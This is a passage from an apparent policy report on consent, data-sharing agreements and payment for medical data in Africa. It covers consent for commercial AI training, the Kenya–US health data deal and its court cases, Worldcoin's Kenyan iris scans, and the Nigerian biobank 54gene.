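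One person can't represent a country's committees, and Cengiz and colleagues recruited partly through Stellenbosch's professional contacts. Members who agree to discuss data sharing in English for 45 minutes are probably better informed than average, so the interviews may understate the need for training.

Newer work in Nigeria suggests the same. In *Knowledge and Recommendations of Stakeholders Regarding Ethical Oversight*, Adebamowo, Akintola and colleagues (2025) interviewed 65 researchers, committee members and policymakers about health research that uses data science. Fifty had general training in research ethics, but only eight had training in the ethics of data science, most of it short, and 60 saw a need for it. Only 12 of the 65 sat on ethics committees, so the figures describe the field as a whole rather than its ethics reviewers. The December 2025 paper describes the study's methods,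 and the interviewees' recommendations had not yet been published.

Nigeria's national code requires committee review even when researchers use existing data, but Adebamowo and colleagues warn that committees lack the resources and power to police foreign companies. A Nigerian committee can refuse a request from a university in Ibadan, but it can do little about a developer abroad who has already downloaded the data.

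### Does research consent cover a commercial AI model?

Suppose a company wanted to use SIREN's brain images to train stroke-detection software and sell it to hospitals. H3Africa's terms for its stroke genetics data allow research on health and disease that is consistent with participants' consent and doesn't identify them. If the same terms applied to the images, the company could argue that detecting strokes is about health. But a participant who had agreed to "medical research" might have expected a university to do it, and might object strongly to a commercial product.

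When a consent form doesn't mention companies, the older convention would have favoured the company, whereas ASSAf's advice and the H3Africa webinar favour the participant. Favouring the participant is the better rule for data that researchers have yet to collect. A question about companies adds one line to the form, and researchers are much better placed than patients to know that companies may ask for the data. The answer is less clear for data already collected. If researchers can't find the participants, refusing every company could deny patients in the same country a useful tool. An ethics committee could reasonably approve a company's request in that case, on the condition that local hospitals can afford the product.

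A less direct route is harder to control. A university could train a model under research consent, publish it, and later license it to a company without sharing any scans. The H3Africa array is a useful precedent, because it provoked years of argument even though Illumina never received anyone's individual data. People who object to a company profiting from their data are unlikely to care whether it receives the files or only what someone learned from them. Unlike a list of common DNA variants, a model can also sometimes reveal details of its training data.

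Broad consent also relies on a committee to review each new use, but that check weakens once a finished model is public. A committee may approve training a model to find strokes, and a developer may later adapt it to estimate people's risk of dementia for an insurer. The insurer doesn't need the original scans, so it never applies to H3Africa. Access committees could partly address this by attaching conditions to the model as well as the data, such as a ban on certain uses and a duty to report any sale, though they would still have to find out about breaches.

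*Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026) proposes that companies ask for separate opt-in consent to AI training. The consent form would explain what data the company will use, what it will develop and what commercial arrangements it has made. The paper focuses on therapy transcripts, mainly in the United States, and justifies the rule by the stigma of mental illness. The argument extends easily to African records that reveal HIV status or inherited disease, but it is weaker for an anonymous X-ray of a broken wrist, where a clear notice and a chance to refuse might be enough.

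### What can someone withdraw after training?

H3Africa's definition of broad consent includes the option to withdraw, and POPIA gives participants a similar right. Both protections weaken as data move from the hospital into a shared archive and then into a model. Larrauri and colleagues note that trained models can persist after a person withdraws consent.

ASSAf's exceptions are an imperfect guide. A finished model resembles a published average in some ways, and nobody expects a journal to recalculate an average because one participant has left. But a company can keep selling a model for years and retrain it on the same files. It therefore makes sense to treat the current version as finished and leave the person's data out of the next one. Removing one scan from a training set of thousands would rarely change a model's accuracy noticeably. Retraining immediately after each withdrawal could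 be very expensive, but leaving one file out of a run that is already due adds little cost.

Anonymisation works against the right to withdraw. The list that connects John Smith to Participant 001 creates a privacy risk, but it also lets staff find his scan and delete it. Once they destroy the list, he can no longer withdraw, so a project can't offer both complete anonymity and withdrawal at any time. An honest consent form would give a date after which the hospital will destroy the list or release the data, as Penda did when it let patients withdraw until 15 days after its study.

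### Tiered and dynamic consent in practice

The evidence on alternatives to broad consent in Africa comes from experience rather than controlled trials. H3Africa's projects show that African researchers can use tiered consent in large studies, but one of the few groups to try it gave it up. Munung and colleagues report that the group did so for "pragmatic reasons", which could mean anything from confused participants to the cost of tracking everyone's choices.

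Software can reduce the second of those problems. Consent codes are short standard labels that show an archive what participants allowed. H3Africa's data managers have matched each project's permissions to these codes. Tiered consent would need a code for each person, because people in the same study may choose differently. A database can easily store these individual codes if staff record the choices correctly at the clinic.

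There is even less evidence on dynamic consent. Staunton and colleagues found growing success in rich countries but very few African examples. Munung and colleagues nevertheless recommend it in their comparison of data laws, because it lets people approve particular purposes as they arise. That could satisfy even the strict reading of POPIA. But an archive limited to people who respond online would over-represent younger people in cities. Text messages or a question at the next clinic visit would reach more people, though perhaps not those who had changed numbers or stopped attending.

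The claim that tiered consent is too complicated for African patients is a guess until someone tests it in a proper trial, and the Tanzanian finding about literacy is some reason to doubt it. Such a trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign clinics to use a broad or a tiered consent form, then compare how many patients agree, what they remember six months later and how much it costs to honour their choices.

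### Community and individual consent

Some scholars think the debate gives too much weight to the individual. Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy often summarised as "I am because we are", treats a person's identity and duties as inseparable from relationships with others. Djiberou Mahamadou, Ochasi and Altman (2024), in *Data Ethics in the Era of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, draw on it to argue that chiefs, elders or other leaders, as well as the individual, should consent to research. They still require each person's explicit consent before a developer trains AI on identifiable data, and they want institutions to put the common interest before corporate profit.

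In *Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance*, Maduka, Akintola and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who work with huge datasets can't realistically ask everyone for consent, so a community's consent may be more workable. An AI tool can also harm a whole group, for example by linking an ethnic group with a stigmatised disease, and no individual can consent on the group's behalf. Maduka and colleagues pair Ubuntu with Omoluabi, a Yoruba ideal of good character, which would make leaders and researchers accountable for serving the community.

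The point about group harm is strong because if one member of a small indigenous group gives DNA, the results may reveal something about members who refused. Community leaders may also be easier to find years later than individual donors.

The case for replacing individual consent is much weaker. Researchers often can't contact people whose records are already archived, but a nurse can ask a patient at the clinic. Leaders may also misjudge what their people want, as the Yoruba elders in Ogunrin's study misjudged what older residents wanted. Maduka and colleagues recognise that an elite could capture the process, and they rely on peer oversight and community engagement to prevent this. Those safeguards may not help a woman whose chief wants the clinic that a company has promised in return for data.

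It is also unclear who could speak for the patients in a hospital archive. A San community has its own representatives and has published a code of conduct for researchers, but people who had a brain scan in Lagos over the past ten years may have nothing else in common. For them, patients' representatives on the access committee would be a more practical form of collective control than a chief's signature. ASSAf sensibly advises that a leader's permission may be necessary, but that researchers should normally get the individual's as well.

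## Health data in the agreement between Kenya and the United States

Governments can agree to share health data without asking each patient. On 4 December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a Data Sharing Agreement and a Cooperation Framework that funds Kenyan health programmes. Kenya's High Court suspended the framework two weeks later, after a challenge based partly on privacy. The Court of Appeal has since let the framework go ahead, but no court has decided whether it is lawful.

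### What the framework pays for

The United States plans to provide up to $1.6 billion over five years, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Kenya sign five-year, $2.5 billion health cooperation framework* (2025). The money is for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, maternal and child health, polio eradication, and outbreak detection and response. Kenya pledged to raise its own health spending by $850 million over the same period.

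US funding will fall every year, from $414 million in 2026 to $161 million in 2030, according to a speech in Nairobi by the US chief of mission (Burns, *Kenya*, 2026). Most earlier aid went to outside organisations that ran the programmes. Under the framework, the United States increasingly reimburses the Kenyan government, which must meet agreed milestones. Kenya will also gradually move more than 13,000 US-supported health workers onto its own payroll, according to a report on the Cabinet's approval of the framework in June (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

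Kenya had little room to refuse. According to Burns, more than 1.3 million Kenyans receive HIV treatment through the partnership, and the US provides about half of the country's HIV, tuberculosis and malaria supplies. Needing these medicines puts the government under a pressure much like undue inducement, and no ethics committee reviews the offer.

Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, point out that later payments depend on results, and that both sides need health data to check those results.

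### What the data agreement says

The Data Sharing Agreement lasts seven years, two years longer than the funding. According to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*, the United States will put $175 million into Kenya's data systems over that time. Kenya will supply "aggregate-level data from aggregate systems, dashboards, and reporting tools". Aggregate data are totals, such as the number of people in a county who started HIV treatment in March.

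The agreement restricts the sharing of individual records but doesn't ban it. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* (2026) quotes the clause: "to the maximum extent practical, Kenya shall not provide individual level data". The same clause covers information that identifies a person. Kenya can therefore share such data when withholding them is impractical, and the quoted text includes no rule on who decides that. The agreement also requires the United States to report breaches involving personally identifiable information, which suggests that the negotiators thought some might be shared.

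*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) sets out the agreement's other main terms and their weaknesses. Maleche and Wafula work for KELIN, a Kenyan legal organisation that campaigns on HIV and human rights.

| Subject | Term | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The United States may use the data only for purposes of the framework | Kenya has no clear way to check |
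| Ownership | Kenya remains the sole owner of the data and all intellectual property rights | Kenya may be unable to make the United States delete data or keep them out of other datasets |
| Law | Kenyan law prevails if the two countries' laws conflict | Enforcement and remedies are uncertain |
| Confidentiality | The United States must take "all reasonable measures" to protect the information | Compliance depends largely on trust |

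The risk to patients also depends on a list that the governments agreed to draw up but had not yet written when they signed. It was to specify the data systems covered, the data in each, the authorised users and the kind of access. Giving a few US officials monthly totals would carry little risk for patients, but letting them log in to an electronic records system would carry far more.

The United States could also get individual data through audits. The framework lets it examine data at up to 5% of health facilities, chosen at random. These audits are partly meant to check compliance with the Helms Amendment, a US law that bars foreign aid from paying for abortion as a method of family planning. County totals don't show what a clinic spent on a particular patient's care, so an auditor may want to see individual files. Kenya negotiated a safeguard that requires its data protection commissioner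 to agree before it shares information for an audit.

### Do the terms allow AI training?

The agreement does not mention AI, according to the legal researcher Shirley Genga in JURIST's *Kenya’s Health Data Deal With the US* (2026). Commentators disagree about whether its general terms rule out AI training. Maleche and colleagues read the agreement as expressly prohibiting any use outside the framework's purposes. Munga and Mosero find no binding limit on secondary use or on passing data to others, and warn that Kenyan data could end up in datasets used to train AI models.

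Maleche and colleagues' reading seems right for data supplied under the Data Sharing Agreement, since they cite a specific article that limits how the United States may use the data. Munga and Mosero's warning partly concerns data on pathogens. The agreement's permitted purposes are still broad and include surveillance and analytics, so a US agency could plausibly train a model to forecast malaria outbreaks. A company that wanted to build a diagnostic product for sale would have a much weaker case.

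The form of the data may restrict developers more than the agreement's wording does. County totals, like DHIS2 reports, can't train a diagnostic model, but they are enough to forecast cases or demand for medicines. The risk of unwanted AI training is therefore greatest if individual records are shared under the "maximum extent practical" exception.

Officials have described the shared data differently. Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, promised that it would be "de-identified and aggregated", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). In November 2026 the US envoy Carla Benini defended the deal by saying that patient data are anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). The two assurances agree if Benini meant totals, but a file with one row per patient and no names might also be called anonymised. Such a file isn't aggregated, and a developer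 could train a model on it.

Genga also notes that a finished model keeps what it learned. Kenya's ownership of the data would therefore be of limited help once someone had trained a model on them.

The investment in data systems could matter more to Kenyan developers than any data sent to the United States. Pulse's *Is Kenya giving away health data to the U.S.?* (2025) describes plans to connect national health databases and put more digital tools in clinics. These changes could ease the shortage of digital records if Kenyan researchers can get permission to use them.

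### What Kenyan law requires

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health data as sensitive personal data. Anyone who handles it must collect it for a specific and legitimate purpose, take only what is necessary and keep it no longer than needed. Sending it abroad requires adequate safeguards or the patient's consent. The courts have already enforced the Act against a foreign project, ordering Worldcoin to delete Kenyans' biometric data.

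Under Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023, health data are a strategic national asset and must be stored in the country. Munga and Mosero report that the Act allows transfers abroad only under certain conditions, such as when a patient travels for treatment. They conclude that routine sharing with the United States appears to fall outside those exceptions. Regulations under the Data Protection Act also require data from primary and secondary care to be stored or processed locally unless the two countries have reciprocal safeguards. Munga and Mosero see few safeguards in the deal.

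The government can answer that the agreement requires compliance with both Acts. People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement* (2025) quotes the clause. But under that clause, if the Digital Health Act forbids a transfer that the United States needs to verify results, Kenya would have to withhold the data and might lose money as a result.

Privacy laws usually protect information about identifiable people, so totals such as a county's malaria count would normally fall outside them, much as de-identified data fall outside South Africa's Act. On that view, Kenya would not need anyone's consent to send most of the data it has promised.

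The lawyer Peter Wena objects in The Standard's *Suspect health deal* that individuals "cannot realistically consent" to deals between states. That is true, but individual consent works poorly for disease statistics. If people with HIV could opt out of the count, the ministry would order too few drugs. The objection is much stronger for individual records, because a clinic can ask each patient for consent, as Penda's clinics in Nairobi did.

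### Why removing names may not be enough

Re-identification means working out who a record or statistic describes after someone has removed the names. The usual method is to link the remaining details to another source. A nameless hospital record may still give a date of birth, sex, village and date of admission, and few people share all four. Anyone with a staff list or a local news report about an accident may be able to identify the patient. Munga and Mosero cite studies in which researchers linked supposedly de-identified hospital and insurance data to named people. AI can make the search faster and combine more sources.

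Totals are safer, but small ones can still expose a person. If a monthly report shows that a clinic tested one girl aged 15 to 19 for HIV and that her test was positive, anyone who saw her go in for the test knows the result. Subtracting one total from another can also expose people. If one report gives 140 HIV patients in a district and another gives 139 without the district's smallest clinic, that clinic has one HIV patient.

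Data managers can reduce these risks by hiding small counts, as Google's team did when fewer than ten SCIN contributors shared the same details. They also have to check whether subtracting one report from another would reveal a small count. Kenya and the United States could add a minimum group size to their list of covered systems without losing much useful information, because planning a national HIV programme doesn't require counts of one.

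A leak can harm people other than the person it identifies. Maleche and colleagues warn that people who fear surveillance or punishment may avoid HIV and tuberculosis testing. They want explicit barriers between health data and law enforcement, immigration control and employers. They also recommend that the data protection commissioner scrutinise such agreements and that independent auditors check compliance.

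### The case in Kenya's courts

Opposition began before the signing. On 2 December 2025 the whistleblower Nelson Amenya posted what appeared to be a US template and said it would open Kenya's whole national health database. Kenyans could not check his claim at the time because the government published the real texts, on the health ministry's website, only after the signing.

The Consumers Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah each went to court. On 11 December the High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions. Omtatah said the same day that health data "belong to each individual", Kenyans.co.ke reported in *Omtatah Breaks Silence After Court Ruled on His Petition* (2025).

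On 19 December Justice Chacha Mwita extended the suspension to the entire framework. According to the ruling, the High Court of Kenya's *Okoiti v Prime Cabinet Secretary And Cabinet For Foreign and Diaspora Affairs* (2025), Omtatah argued that the framework was a treaty and so needed public consultation and Parliament's approval. He also argued that nobody may share a person's medical data without their permission. He objected that the government had committed $850 million without involving Parliament and had made decisions about health workers that were the counties' to make.

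The government replied that the framework was non-binding and did not need Parliament's approval. It called the case premature because implementation had not begun. It also said the sudden withdrawal of US money earlier in 2025 had threatened treatment, staffing and data systems, with "potentially catastrophic" effects.

Mwita suspended the framework until a full hearing, without deciding who was right, because he found that Omtatah had an arguable case and that a breach of constitutional rights could not be undone later. A doctors' union and HIV groups then asked the High Court to lift the suspension. The court let them join the case but refused their request because the government had already begun an appeal, according to Nation.

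The consumer federation later tried to drop its petition. Justice Nyaundi refused because the case raised constitutional questions of public interest, and decided to hear both petitions together on 25 May 2026, as Citizen Digital's *Court declines to withdraw petition challenging Kenya-US health deal* reported.

On 12 May, three Court of Appeal judges lifted the order of 19 December, according to Capital FM (2026). allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes the reasons they gave in October. The government had told them that the freeze threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million people and that interrupted treatment could lead to drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. The judges agreed that some patients risked "losing their lives which is an irreversible consequence". They also feared that the United States might move the money elsewhere, leaving nothing to implement if the government won its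 appeal.

Both courts therefore based their decisions on irreversible harm. The Court of Appeal's concern was more urgent, because patients can die before a constitutional case is decided. But patients' need for medicine doesn't show that the data terms are acceptable. A narrower order, like the one of 11 December, could have blocked data transfers while maintaining the supply of medicines, but only if the United States had agreed to pay without the data, or with less of it.

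It is unclear whether the December order against data sharing still applies, because the Court of Appeal set aside only the later order. The judges did not decide whether the framework violates privacy, whether Parliament had to approve it, or whether it conflicts with the rules on public money and county powers. The privacy case was ongoing in late November 2026.

### Similar agreements in other countries

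*Extractive Bilateralism* (Acuña Luna, 2026) reports that 34 countries had signed health agreements of this kind with the United States by 1 July 2026. Most of the texts are not public. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examined seven that the State Department had briefly posted online or that had been leaked.

All seven agreements give the United States direct access to data for audits. Six require the partner government to negotiate a broader data-sharing arrangement, and the seventh, Mozambique's, refers to a shared "health data exchange". Most last five to ten years, but Rwanda's lasts 25. A country that refuses audit access could lose its funding, which ranges from $124 million for Liberia to $1.8 billion for Nigeria.

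| Country | Protection for patients' data that Human Rights Watch found | Refers to sending disease specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | The preamble affirms the right to protect personal data under national law | Yes |
| Kenya | National law and the data commissioner's agreement apply to audits | No |
| Liberia | No explicit privacy safeguard for abortion-related monitoring | No |
| Mozambique | No explicit privacy safeguard for abortion-related monitoring | Yes |
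| Nigeria | "Regulated" access for audits, without details | Yes, if a committee approves each case |
| Rwanda | No explicit privacy safeguard for abortion-related monitoring | Yes |
| Uganda | Data activities must comply with national data protection law | Yes |

Kenya's framework applies national law only to audits, which Human Rights Watch criticises. However, the organisation's assessment does not cover the separate Data Sharing Agreement, which applies Kenyan law to the rest of the data. Patients in Liberia and Mozambique have weaker legal protection because neither country has a comprehensive, binding data protection law.

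Under the specimen terms, a country might receive little in return. A leaked template would let the United States pass samples and related data to up to ten American organisations outside government. If one of them developed a vaccine mainly from those samples, the United States would "prioritize" the supplying country's request, but only after meeting its own needs. In its press release on the assessment, Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that the seven agreements do not forbid sharing patients' data with American drug companies without the patients' consent.

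Kenya secured better terms than those in the template. According to Devex, the United States had asked for 25 years of access to outbreak data, and Kenya limited that access. Kenya was the first to sign, so other governments could have used its terms as a starting point, but Rwanda still accepted 25 years.

Some governments rejected the offer. Zimbabwe withdrew from talks because of data sharing, and its information secretary, Nick Mangwana, said aid "should empower nations, not create dependencies". Ghana withdrew in April 2026, also citing the breadth of the data demands. Zambia had not signed by June. Its draft made health aid depend on a second agreement, which the New York Times reported would require changes to how Zambia governs its minerals. Governments can refuse, but patients may go without medicines if no other donor supplies them.

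### The African Union's framework

African Union member states have validated the African Continental Health Data Governance Framework, a set of shared principles. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) announced this on 22 October in a statement published by allAfrica, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework is meant to guide national laws and set common safeguards for privacy and security, including safeguards against data misuse and biased algorithms.

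Its main proposal on sharing is a federated approach, in which countries exchange information while each keeps control of its national system. In a typical arrangement, a ministry in Nairobi might answer an agreed question about cholera cases without sending the underlying records to Addis Ababa. Federated learning applies the same idea to training models, though it is unclear from the announcement whether the framework covers it.

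The announcement promises lawful, ethical and equitable use of data, but does not say when patients must be asked for consent or what a country should receive if a company profits. The World Health Organization's planned system for sharing pathogen samples would give countries that supply them a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Munga and Mosero note that the US agreements lack such provisions.

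The framework has been validated but not yet adopted. Africa CDC still has to add the amendments that member states agreed and take the framework through the African Union's policy process. It expects the Union to consider the framework in 2027. Governments would then have to implement it through their own laws and institutions, with technical help from Africa CDC and the campaign group Transform Health.

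Common rules could strengthen a health minister's position in talks with a much richer donor, because every neighbouring country would have to refuse the same clauses. They would come late for countries that have already signed agreements. Kenya's seven-year data agreement should run until about 2032, and its terms would stay the same under the African Union's framework unless the two governments renegotiated them or Kenya changed its law.

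## Paying people for their data in Kenya and sharing profits in Nigeria

Few of the patients whose scans and photographs are in African medical datasets were paid for them. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, offered Kenyans digital tokens in return for iris scans, which a court later ordered it to delete. Iris scans are not medical records, but Kenyan law treats both biometric and health data as sensitive, so the ruling matters to anyone who wants to pay patients for data. In Nigeria, the genetics company 54gene collected patients' samples on the understanding that Africans would benefit later, but it ran out of money within four years.

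### What Worldcoin paid for

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin. Its stated aim was to reliably tell humans from AI online, according to Tech Policy Press. The company Tools for Humanity ran the project and used a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises and faces. Iris patterns differ from person to person, so software can compare a new scan with earlier ones and block repeat registrations.

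Worldcoin offered each person 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings ($45), according to the data protection commissioner's submissions in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (High Court of Kenya, 2025). That was nearly half the monthly minimum wage for a Nairobi labourer. A speaker on AfriSpeech's lowest rate would have had to work nine hours to earn as much. Worldcoin also paid its local operators for each person they enrolled, so the people explaining the scan earned more when fewer people refused.

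Alex Blania, another founder, told a parliamentary committee that about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by the time the government suspended the project on 2 August 2023, Mwananchi reports. *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, published by CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts that many registrations within a week of the launch. That seems doubtful, because it also dates the first scans to May 2021, and Blania's total may include people from those earlier trials. If all 350,000 had claimed 25 tokens, the scans would have cost nearly $16 million at the commissioner's valuation. But the project paid in its own currency, and anyone who kept the tokens risked a fall in their price.

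The commissioner told the court that Worldcoin's consent form asked for a single consent to several uses, including comparing identities, training AI models on iris images and training staff, so nobody could accept the identity check and refuse the AI training. The form's opening paragraph covered sending iris data to Germany and other countries to train neural networks. The papers on PASSION and eSkinHealth report nothing as explicit about their own forms. Some people probably never saw Worldcoin's form, because government investigators found that its staff had installed the app for users and accepted the terms on their behalf.

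### The suspension and the 2025 ruling

The commissioner's office had known about the scans for more than a year before the suspension. It discovered them in March 2022 and in June told Tools for Humanity to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days, or until the company had shown a clear legal basis for using it. On 14 September the company's lawyers replied that their clients would go ahead. The next day, the office issued the German branch of Tools for Humanity a certificate of registration as a data controller, meaning a body that decides how personal data are used. People could easily mistake registration for approval of a project.

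In May 2023 the commissioner ordered the companies to stop collecting data, but Worldcoin launched publicly in July. The government suspended it within weeks. The High Court then barred any new data processing until it had heard the case, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported. In September the commissioner cancelled the companies' registrations. The commissioner's office had found the consent invalid, which also made it unlawful to send the scans abroad, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023).

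The Katiba Institute, which campaigns on Kenya's constitution, and four other organisations took Worldcoin to court. Tools for Humanity argued that people took part voluntarily and with informed consent. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that the consent was "neither free, specific, nor informed". She thought the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people who did not know their privacy rights, and wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". She also found no evidence that Worldcoin had adequately addressed the risks. She held that a single consent cannot cover a broad and indefinite range of uses.

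A health project could make most of the same mistakes. The last column of the table is an inference from the ruling.

| Worldcoin's practice | Objection under Kenyan law | Equivalent in a health dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in return for a scan | People may agree only to get the reward | Cash or a free test only for patients who give their data |
| One consent for identity checks, AI training and staff training | Each use needs its own consent | One signature for treatment, research and a commercial AI product |
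| Staff accepted the terms for users | People must know what they are agreeing to | A clerk ticks the box for the patient |
| Scans sent abroad without proof of safeguards | The receiving country must protect the data adequately | Uploading hospital scans to a foreign archive |

The rule on separate consents causes the most difficulty for medical research because, read literally, it would threaten any broad consent form, as would the strict reading of South Africa's POPIA. A hospital whose ethics committee reviews each new study has a better argument than Worldcoin had, but Aburili did not have to decide such a case.

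The ruling does not outlaw payment for data. Aburili's order bars Worldcoin from relying on consent induced by its own cryptocurrency, and her reasoning repeatedly links the reward with poor explanation. She did not specify a maximum acceptable payment. The campaigners had also asked her to make the government issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, but she declined because the commissioner had shown that work on legislation was under way. The judgment therefore gives a Kenyan hospital little help in deciding how much to pay patients for their scans.

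Aburili gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The confirmation covers "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens" but does not address any models trained on the images, which could still be in use.

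No appeal appears to have been reported. Prosecutors had already closed a criminal case, and in June 2024 the company announced it would resume work in Kenya, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. In January 2026 it was still interested in returning under a revised arrangement.

### When payment becomes undue inducement

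Critics often accuse schemes like Worldcoin of coercion, but undue inducement is the more fitting charge. Undue inducement means offering something so attractive that it distorts people's judgement of the risk. Coercion, in the strict sense used by most ethicists, means threatening to make someone worse off if they refuse. Worldcoin's tokens were an offer rather than a threat, because people who refused an Orb scan lost nothing they already had.

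A large payment is not by itself an undue inducement. Paying forty-five dollars for a blood-pressure reading that is deleted the same day would be generous and almost harmless. Paying the same sum for an iris scan is harder to defend, because people can't change their irises after a theft the way they can change a password. A genome can't be changed either, and it also reveals information about relatives who were never paid.

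The argument from poverty is that a mother who can't afford food this week can't properly weigh 7,000 shillings against a loss of privacy in five years, so she is only formally free to refuse. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) called Worldcoin's data collection predatory and objected that it had targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion.

The usual reply is that withdrawing the offer leaves her just as poor, with one fewer option. Nora Mbagathi, the Katiba Institute's director, complained after the deletion that Africans are treated as "an extractable data source", and a ban on payment would make that extraction cheaper for any company that can collect the same data from unpaid volunteers. Barring payment only to the poor would be even stranger, since a salaried clerk could sell a scan that a street trader would have to give away.

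Both arguments can be right about the same offer, because one is about how well she understood the risk and the other is about whether the price was fair. A payment can be large enough that a hungry person agrees without reading the form, and still be small compared with what the company expects to earn. Cutting the payment would help people consider the risk but make the price less fair.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2005 that worries about undue inducement are largely misplaced once an ethics committee has found a study's risks reasonable for unpaid volunteers, because payment can't make those risks unreasonable. This argument works well for a drug trial, where the committee can examine the dose and the side effects, but less well for data shared for unspecified uses, where the committee can't confirm that the risks are reasonable. Paying for data is therefore easiest to justify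 when the consent form limits who may use them and for what.

Payment also makes it harder to handle withdrawal of consent. Under Kenya's regulations, consent isn't freely given if people suffer for withdrawing it, and the campaigners argued that losing the tokens would count as suffering. A health project could avoid this by letting patients keep the money even if they withdraw. Some people would take the payment and withdraw the next day, but the project could budget for that.

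### Does money make people overlook risk?

In 2021, Halpern and colleagues tested whether higher payments make people care less about a study's risks by varying the payment offered for joining two real American trials. In both trials, higher payments did not weaken the link between how risky people thought the study was and whether they joined. In the trial on giving up smoking, 22% of people agreed to join for nothing, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. In the other, which encouraged patients to walk more, payment made no clear difference to how many people joined.

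Higher payments can make people more wary. Cryder and colleagues found in 2010 that Americans assumed a better-paid study was more dangerous, and spent longer reading about its risks. A high payment for brain scans might likewise make patients wary and lead them to ask why the buyer wants the scans.

An experiment by the economist Sandro Ambuehl is less reassuring. He offered people either $3 or $30 to eat insects and let them choose between a video on reasons for eating them and one on reasons against. Those offered $30 were more likely to choose the favourable video. This can be rational, since someone who has almost decided to accept may want help going through with it. But it suggests that a well-paid patient might listen only to the reassuring parts of a consent talk. Staff can guard against that by explaining the risks before they mention the payment, or by asking patients to repeat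 the risks in their own words.

These results are weak evidence about Kenya. The participants were mostly far better off than the people queueing for the Orb, and they faced immediate physical risks rather than the risks of selling data that a company might reuse for decades. The African evidence is mostly about what participants think of payments. For example, older South Africans in AWI-Gen wanted larger ones. A direct test would be easy to run. A hospital could offer randomly chosen patients different sums for the use of an anonymised X-ray, then ask them a week later who might use it and what could go wrong.

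### How African guidelines set payments

Some African ethics bodies base payment on taking part in research rather than on the value of the data. South Africa's national guidelines base payment on time, inconvenience and expenses. Researchers pay for time at the going rate for unskilled work, whatever the participant normally earns, and add the cost of travel. Nyangulu and colleagues reported in 2019 that Malawi's national committee had recommended a flat sum equivalent to $10 a visit. A flat sum is simpler to check, but it pays the same for a short interview as for a day of tests.

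The South African method would have produced a much smaller payment than Worldcoin's. A Nairobi labourer who earns the minimum wage of about 15,200 shillings a month for 200 hours of work makes 76 shillings an hour. Paying that rate for two hours of queueing and scanning, plus 200 shillings for bus fares, comes to about 350 shillings. Worldcoin's tokens were worth 20 times that, so nearly all of the payment was for the scan rather than for time or travel.

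Payment for time rarely tempts anyone to take a serious risk, and it pays a banker and a farm worker equally for their time. But it fits data collection poorly because the guidelines were written for studies in which people turn up and undergo procedures. A patient whose old scan is already in the archive spends no time and so receives nothing, even if a company later builds a profitable product from the archive. Any return for stored records has to come through benefit-sharing, which is what 54gene offered.

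### How 54gene collected samples

Abasi Ene-Obong, a cancer biologist, co-founded 54gene in 2019 to build Africa's largest biobank, which drug companies could search for new treatments. Soon after the company raised its first $4.5 million, he told Research Professional News that more than 50 doctors recruited patients and obtained their consent at ten Nigerian hospitals, which together saw nearly two million patients a year. The company told FairPlanet that the network later grew to more than 17 hospitals across all six of Nigeria's geopolitical zones.

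Patients gave broad consent and agreed to let 54gene contact them again. The company took a sample, asked about family history and copied clinical information from the patient's case file, so it was building a health dataset as well as a store of DNA. Ene-Obong said the company translated the information into several languages, and that patients could "always pull out their samples whenever they want". Review boards at all ten hospitals had vetted the procedures, according to NRI Digital, which describes the samples as voluntary donations.

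The doctors did have an incentive, because Ene-Obong planned to give data to some of those who helped collect samples, for their own research. This resembled H3Africa's period of exclusive access, but it also gave doctors a reason to recruit their own patients, who may have found it hard to say no. Worldcoin's commission for operators created a similar but cruder conflict of interest.

Ene-Obong was much vaguer about what patients would get. He hoped for better medicines and planned a laboratory in Nigeria offering cheap genetic tests. He ruled out selling data to insurers. He was sure that the company did not want to work with "no benefit going back to the continent", but in the interview he named no percentage, fund or contract that would give patients or their communities a share of its income. When the interviewer asked whether Africans would control access to the data, he said 54gene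 wanted to be "the voice of Africans" and would not exclude others.

This offered patients too little inducement to be an undue one. Exploitation is a more fitting complaint, because patients supplied material that the company intended to use commercially, and their return depended on the company's goodwill and survival.

### Why 54gene closed

54gene raised $45 million in three rounds, according to TechCabal's *After raising $45m in two years, 54gene is shutting down* (2023). It also earned at least $20 million from COVID-19 testing, two people who knew the business told TechCabal. It used that success to launch a chain of diagnostic laboratories in 2021. The chain spent heavily and returned less than expected, and sequencing DNA was expensive too. By mid-2022 the company was out of money and cutting jobs and salaries.

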